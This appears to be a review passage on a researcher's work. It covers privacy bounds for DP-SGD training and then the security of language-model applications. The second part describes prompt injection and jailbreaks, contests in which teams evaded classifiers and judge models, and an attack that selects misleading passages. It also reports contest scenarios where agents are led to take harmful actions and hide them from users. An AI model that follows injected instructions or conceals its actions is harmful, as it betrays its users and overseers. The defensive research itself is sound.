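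An analyst can also combine measurements. If an attacker sees two independent outputs of the same secret, the β* of the pair is at least the product of the separate values. This lower bound can be far below the true value. For three replies from the server, it is 0.125, while the true value is 0.32.

Bayes security is weaker than differential privacy because it averages over outputs, so it can be high even when some outputs reveal a lot. Suppose a survey hides people's answers by replacing most of them at random, with a million possible answers and ε = 10, a loose setting. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues calculated a β* of about 0.978, which means that an attacker choosing between two equally likely answers is right 51.1 per cent of the time. But for about 2 per cent of people, the survey reports one of those two answers, and the attacker can then be almost certain which is true.

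### Bounding an attack from the training settings

Developers who use DP-SGD normally run a program called a privacy accountant, which adds up the privacy lost at each step and reports ε and δ. They must then work out what those numbers mean for a particular attack. In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) instead calculated Bayes security directly from the training settings.

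At each step, DP-SGD selects every record with probability p. It computes each selected record's gradient, the direction in which that record would push the weights, and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C. It adds the gradients together with random noise of standard deviation σC, then adjusts the weights. After T steps, the bound for membership inference is

β* ≥ 1 − erf(p√T / (√2 σ)) − O(√(pT) / σ).

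Here erf is the error function, which is related to the bell curve, and the last term covers an approximation. In reality, a record affects the weights strongly in a few steps and not at all in the rest. The proof replaces this with an effect of p times the full strength at every step, which is much easier to analyse.

If there are 100,000 records and an average of 70 enter each step, p is 0.0007. With 5,000 steps and σ = 2, the quantity inside erf is 0.0007 × 70.7 / 2.83, or 0.0175. The erf of this is about 0.02, so β* is about 0.98 if the last term is ignored. An attacker starting from even odds would be right at most 51 per cent of the time. Halving the noise or running four times as many steps would raise this to 52 per cent.

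The short formula ignores the last term, which comes to about 0.94 in this example using the constants in the paper's proof, against a calculated leakage of 0.02. The theorem alone therefore guarantees almost nothing here, and the short formula has to be checked against an accountant. Cherubin and colleagues did this with p = 0.001. For σ of at least 1, the two values of β* differed by no more than 0.01 for up to 50 passes through the data, and by about 0.02 at 100 passes. For smaller σ the error was large, and they advised against using the formula. Even an error of 0.01 would matter to someone aiming for a β* of 0.98, since it is half the permitted leakage.

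The formula takes orders of magnitude less time to compute than the accountant, so a developer can try many settings before training. It also gives a tighter limit on an attacker's accuracy than a general conversion from ε. For a model trained on US census records with ε of about 0.5, the limit is 55 per cent with the formula and 62 per cent with the general conversion. The formula is less precise for attackers who want very few false alarms. In one test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, Bayes security gave a limit of 3.8 per cent on the share of members an attacker could find, whereas a fuller but slower analysis gave 1.2 per cent.

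*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) has since given a closed formula for the noise, with no unspecified error term. The formula applies to a different sampling scheme, in which each record is used in one randomly chosen step per pass. When a pass has many steps, the formula gives at most about 1.4 times the minimum noise needed.

The 2024 paper also covers attribute inference, where the attacker knows most of a record and wants one sensitive value. During training, the program measures how much changing that value would alter each gradient. On a dataset of shoppers' purchases, the limit on the attacker's success was 51 per cent for inferring one purchase, compared with 57 per cent for inferring membership. A developer who needs to protect only the attribute could therefore add less noise. The measurement is slow when the attribute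 has many possible values, and publishing the result may reveal who was in the data. The paper gives a faster approximation that should never overstate security, but it reports a higher β*, which indicates more security, for the approximation (0.950) than for the full calculation (0.945).

All these limits assume an attacker who knows every training record except the one under attack and sees the weights after every step. That can happen in federated learning, where several parties train a model together and exchange updates, but not when a company trains in private and releases only the finished model. Cherubin and colleagues tried to find a better bound for the private case and reported that they had failed. A record used early in training changes how the model responds to all the later ones, and their method cannot separate that influence from the rest when the intermediate weights are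 hidden.

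## Securing applications built on language models, 2024 to 2026

An application built on a language model usually combines its operator's instructions, the user's request and any outside documents into one block of text. The model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from material it should only work on. From 2024 Cherubin and his colleagues at Microsoft studied attacks that exploit this.

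In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whose input makes the model produce output that its operator meant to prevent. According to Microsoft, the mildest results include a chatbot talking like a pirate. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, and these instructions divert the model from the user's task. Both attacks threaten retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program answers a question by fetching relevant documents and giving them to a language model with the question.

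### Detecting a change of task

It is hard to define a malicious instruction, because instructions take countless forms and ordinary documents are full of them. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked instead for signs that reading a document had changed the model's task. Cherubin was the third of six authors. Their tool, TaskTracker, uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

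1. The model reads the user's request alone, and the program records the activations at the end of the text.
2. The model reads the request together with the document, and the program records the activations again.
3. The program subtracts the first set from the second, and a simple classifier labels the difference as clean or suspicious.

The researchers trained the classifier on passages from a question-answering dataset, some with an extra instruction inserted, such as a trivia question. They used jailbreaks and malicious instructions only in the test, not in the training data. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random text with an inserted instruction a higher score than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best classifiers scored at least 0.99 on all six models tested. With the model Phi-3 14B the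 score was 0.996, compared with 0.988 for Prompt Shields, Microsoft's commercial text classifier.

A classifier might do this well just by detecting questions. To test this, the researchers compared texts containing an instruction to answer a question with texts that included the same question only in passing, as in "you may be wondering". Activations from an early layer of the network barely separated the two (0.577), but activations from a later layer separated them almost perfectly (0.997).

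The score fell to 0.934 on a harder private dataset with long documents, several languages and unusual encodings, and rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar data. Abdelnabi and colleagues could not explain what the activations capture. *DriftNet* (2026), a later paper on detecting injections, cites a study which found that near-perfect scores for such classifiers can reflect incidental patterns in the test data. *DriftNet* also notes that these methods need access to the model's internals, so customers who can only send inputs to a closed model and read its outputs cannot use them.

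### A public contest

The researchers tried two wordings designed to fool TaskTracker, and neither worked. A public contest, run in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, was a much tougher test. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and lists Cherubin among its core organisers. He had also co-written a paper on a 2024 contest in which teams tried to extract a secret from a model's instructions.

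In LLMail-Inject, a simulated user asked an email assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. The contestant played an outsider who could send one email to the inbox. To succeed, that email had to reach the assistant, escape detection, and make the assistant send a message with specified contents to a specified address. Contestants knew how the defences worked and learned which of these conditions each attempt had met, but they never saw the assistant's replies.

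The first phase combined four scenarios, two models and five defences into 40 challenges. One defence, spotlighting, marks the text of the emails and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it. Three others were a text classifier (Prompt Shields), TaskTracker, and a second language model acting as a judge. The fifth combined the other four. Over both phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 different prompts.

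Fewer than 1 per cent of first-phase attempts succeeded, but this rate understates a determined attacker's chances because teams could try again as often as they liked.

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before first success | Attacks caught in a later replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
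| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | 16.6% | – | 99.8% |

The share of teams is for the scenario in which the attacker had to steal a figure from another email and the assistant was GPT-4o-mini. The average number of attempts covers all scenarios but counts only teams that eventually succeeded. For the replay, the organisers ran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant try to send an email. The combined figure for the replay includes a second version of TaskTracker and excludes spotlighting.

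The judge caught 99.4 per cent of the recorded attacks, but almost a third of the teams that attacked it in that scenario evaded it. A detection rate on recorded attacks therefore overstates the protection against people who can adapt. Cherubin had made the same complaint about website-fingerprinting defences in 2017. TaskTracker with Phi-3 caught just over three quarters of the attacks, despite its earlier score of 0.996. Versions built on newer models caught 88.1 and 94.9 per cent.

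Combining defences made attacks much harder but also caused more false alarms. Of 1,000 genuine emails from the energy company Enron, the text classifier flagged none, the judge 5 per cent, and all the detectors together 10 per cent. Abdelnabi and colleagues considered that too many for a working product.

The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and no team beat the full combination protecting GPT-4o-mini. They had changed several things at once, so the results do not show which change mattered. They added the Conformal Blocklist, which draws on conformal prediction, the subject of some of Cherubin's earlier work. A program generates paraphrases of each known attack sentence and measures how far they are from the original in a numerical representation of meaning. These distances determine how close a new sentence must be for the system to block it. The method can guarantee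 a limit on missed paraphrases, but only if they come from the same paraphrasing program. The guarantee does not hold when an attacker chooses wording to evade the list, so the organisers claimed none against adaptive attacks.

### Highlight and Summarize

Cherubin then turned from detecting attacks to limiting what an attacker could do. He and Paverd described existing probabilistic defences, such as classifiers and carefully worded system instructions, as "relatively easy to bypass", because there are so many possible inputs and undesirable outputs. Most teams in the contest did beat the text classifier, but the combined defences were harder to bypass. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, they stopped five teams in six in the first-phase scenario where the attacker had to steal a figure, and every team in the second phase.

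They released their alternative, Highlight and Summarize, in August 2025 and later revised it. It is for chatbots that answer questions from a company's own documents, where the company trusts the documents but not the users. A malicious user might make the chatbot produce offensive text, promise a discount, or do unrelated work at the company's expense. Other designs, such as CaMeL and FIDES, address the opposite case, where the user is honest but the documents may contain malicious instructions.

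In ordinary RAG, the model that writes the answer receives both the question and the documents. Cherubin and Paverd divided the work between two components. The highlighter uses the question to select relevant passages from the documents. The summariser receives those passages without the question, infers what question they might answer, and writes a reply.

Between the two, an ordinary program checks that every passage appears word for word in a document, does not overlap another passage, and meets a minimum word count. The highlighter may itself be a language model, and an attacker may well jailbreak it. Even then, it can pass on only text already in the documents.

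The minimum length prevents an attacker from assembling a new sentence out of single words. Cherubin and Paverd give the example of a reimbursement policy that contains the words "you", "won", "a", "$10" and "voucher" in different places. If the highlighter could select words one at a time, an attacker could ask it to pick out "You won a $10 voucher". With a five-word minimum, each selection must include the surrounding words, so the attacker can't produce that sentence. They found that even a ten-word minimum had little effect on the passages their highlighters normally chose.

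### Counting the possible answers

Cherubin and Paverd also put a limit on how many different answers an attacker can reliably obtain. Let P be the set of inputs that can reach the model, and let C_β be the set of outputs that at least one of those inputs produces with probability β or more. Then

|C_β| ≤ |P| / β.

The proof uses the fact that the probabilities of all outputs from one input add up to 1, so at most 1/β of them can have probability β or more. Multiplying 1/β by the number of inputs gives the bound.

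Suppose a document has 20 words, the minimum passage is five, and the highlighter may select one passage. There are 16 passages of five words, 15 of six, and so on down to one of 20, for a total of 136. If "reliably" means at least half the time, β is 0.5 and the attacker can obtain at most 272 answers. A user who could type any five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would have 10²⁰ possible inputs. Cherubin and Paverd proved that, as the model's maximum input length grows, the attacker can obtain an exponentially shrinking share of the outputs available to an unrestricted user. The proof assumes that the number of outputs an unrestricted user could obtain is at least proportional to the number of possible inputs.

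A small number of possible answers can still include a harmful one. For example, a staff manual might contain the sentence "Never tell customers that all flights are fully refundable at any time." An attacker could ask the highlighter to select only the last eight words. They pass the check because they are an exact, continuous passage of more than five words, and the summariser may well tell the customer that every flight is refundable. The company would then have made the false promise it wanted to prevent, even though the bound still holds.

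Cherubin and Paverd reply that the operator can scan the documents in advance, sliding a window over each one to find passages that could cause trouble. This has an advantage over filtering users' messages, because the defender knows every permitted passage before an attacker arrives. However, the design allows the highlighter to select several passages, which greatly increases the work of scanning. A 1,000-word document contains 91,056 passages of between five and 100 words, but more than three billion pairs that do not overlap. Cherubin and Paverd correctly note that allowing a fixed number of passages does not change their theoretical conclusion. The operator also needs a way to recognise a dangerous passage, and may have to rely on another imperfect classifier. They left efficient scanning to future research.

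### Tests of security and accuracy

To test security, Cherubin and Paverd took 1,028 prompts that had succeeded in LLMail-Inject and entered them as users' questions. They gave the models a simulated email-sending tool that users were not supposed to be able to trigger. In ordinary RAG, 81 per cent of the prompts triggered it. With the highlighter alone, 93 per cent did, but none made the summariser use the tool. The protection therefore came from the separation, not from a more resistant model.

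No successes in 1,028 attempts would normally be strong evidence that the true success rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for similar prompts. The contestants had written theirs to defeat a different system. Someone attacking Highlight and Summarize would try to control which passages the highlighter selects, as in the voucher example. The paper's introduction lists this adaptive attack among those that the design defeats empirically, but the section on it contains only reasoning and the example, and neither that section nor the appendix gives a success rate.

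The test also used single prompts, but some jailbreaks take several messages. Cherubin appears to have published nothing specifically on these multi-turn jailbreaks. Microsoft's best-known work on them is *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, in which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced the Crescendo attack.

Cherubin and Paverd measured the quality of the answers on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and events, and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They tried several highlighters. The most accurate, Two Steps, first answers the question and then selects the text that supports its answer. They used language models to judge whether answers were correct and which system gave the better one. They then ranked all the versions from these comparisons using Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which higher ratings mean better performance.

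| Measure | Ordinary RAG | Two Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, RepliQA | 94% | 95% |
| Correct answers, BioASQ | 86% | 89% |
| Elo rating, RepliQA | 1104 | 1098 |
| Elo rating, BioASQ | 1197 | 1104 |
| Win rate, RepliQA | 61% | 67% |
| Win rate, BioASQ | 66% | 70% |
| Unanswerable questions declined, RepliQA | 24% | 1% |
| Average time per question | 0.78 s | 8.66 s |

According to the paper's text, Two Steps has the higher Elo rating on both datasets, but in the published ratings ordinary RAG is ahead on both. Two Steps has the higher win rates, which count a tie as half a win. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred Two Steps 4,967 times and ordinary RAG 3,909 times on RepliQA, and 1,614 times against 1,539 on BioASQ. Every system met every other on the same number of questions, so the rating method described in the paper should rank them in the same order as their win rates.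 The published ratings may therefore contain an error. In the first version of the paper, Cherubin and Paverd reported that the judges preferred most of the design's answers to those of standard RAG when the highlighter was a language model. In the revised version, the claim is only that the answers are at least as good for some tasks.

The drawbacks of Two Steps are clearer. It took about 11 times as long as ordinary RAG, although the researchers had not optimised it for speed. About a tenth of the questions in RepliQA cannot be answered from the documents, and Two Steps answered almost all of these instead of declining. For a company worried about false statements, that may matter more than a one-point gain in correctness. A version called Structured declined 40 per cent of the unanswerable questions and took 5.89 seconds.

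The design depends on trustworthy documents and cannot handle questions that require reasoning. If an employee asks for the total of annual leave and national holidays, the summariser may receive both figures but will have no instruction to add them. For yes-or-no questions, Cherubin and Paverd suggest that the highlighter could pass on a "yes" or "no" with the passages, and think this is unlikely to create a new risk. That seems optimistic, because a user who controls the highlighter could turn a refusal of a refund into a promise of one.

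### Prompt injection in 2026

Highlight and Summarize does not protect an assistant that must read untrusted emails or web pages, and that problem remained unsolved in 2026. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reported on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and hide this from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

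Models trained to resist injections can also do well in one test and poorly in another. When the LLMail-Inject organisers replayed attacks from the contest on Meta SecAlign, which has such training, 32 per cent succeeded, compared with under 5 per cent on earlier benchmarks. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested SecAlign on 4,300 prompts from the same contest, and it never sent the forbidden email. But they had also instructed it to flag suspicious content, and it flagged only 55 per cent of the injections, compared with 90 per cent for the model Meta built it from.

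Their main argument is that an attack need not look like an instruction to the model. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In each pair, one email claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act, while the other made an ordinary request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections, had ROC AUC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test was difficult because the classifiers were given only the email, with no information about what the user had authorised. In a separate experiment, an automated attacker that invented plausible circumstances succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99 per cent of a fixed set of attacks.

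Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can solve this. For example, an email may claim that a department head has approved a refund. An assistant that trusts such claims will sometimes pay a fraudster, while one that ignores them all will refuse genuine refunds. Cutting the assistant off from outside content prevents the fraud but also blocks the approval it needs. They recommend that developers give assistants ways to verify such claims, and they describe existing tools for judging context as early steps.
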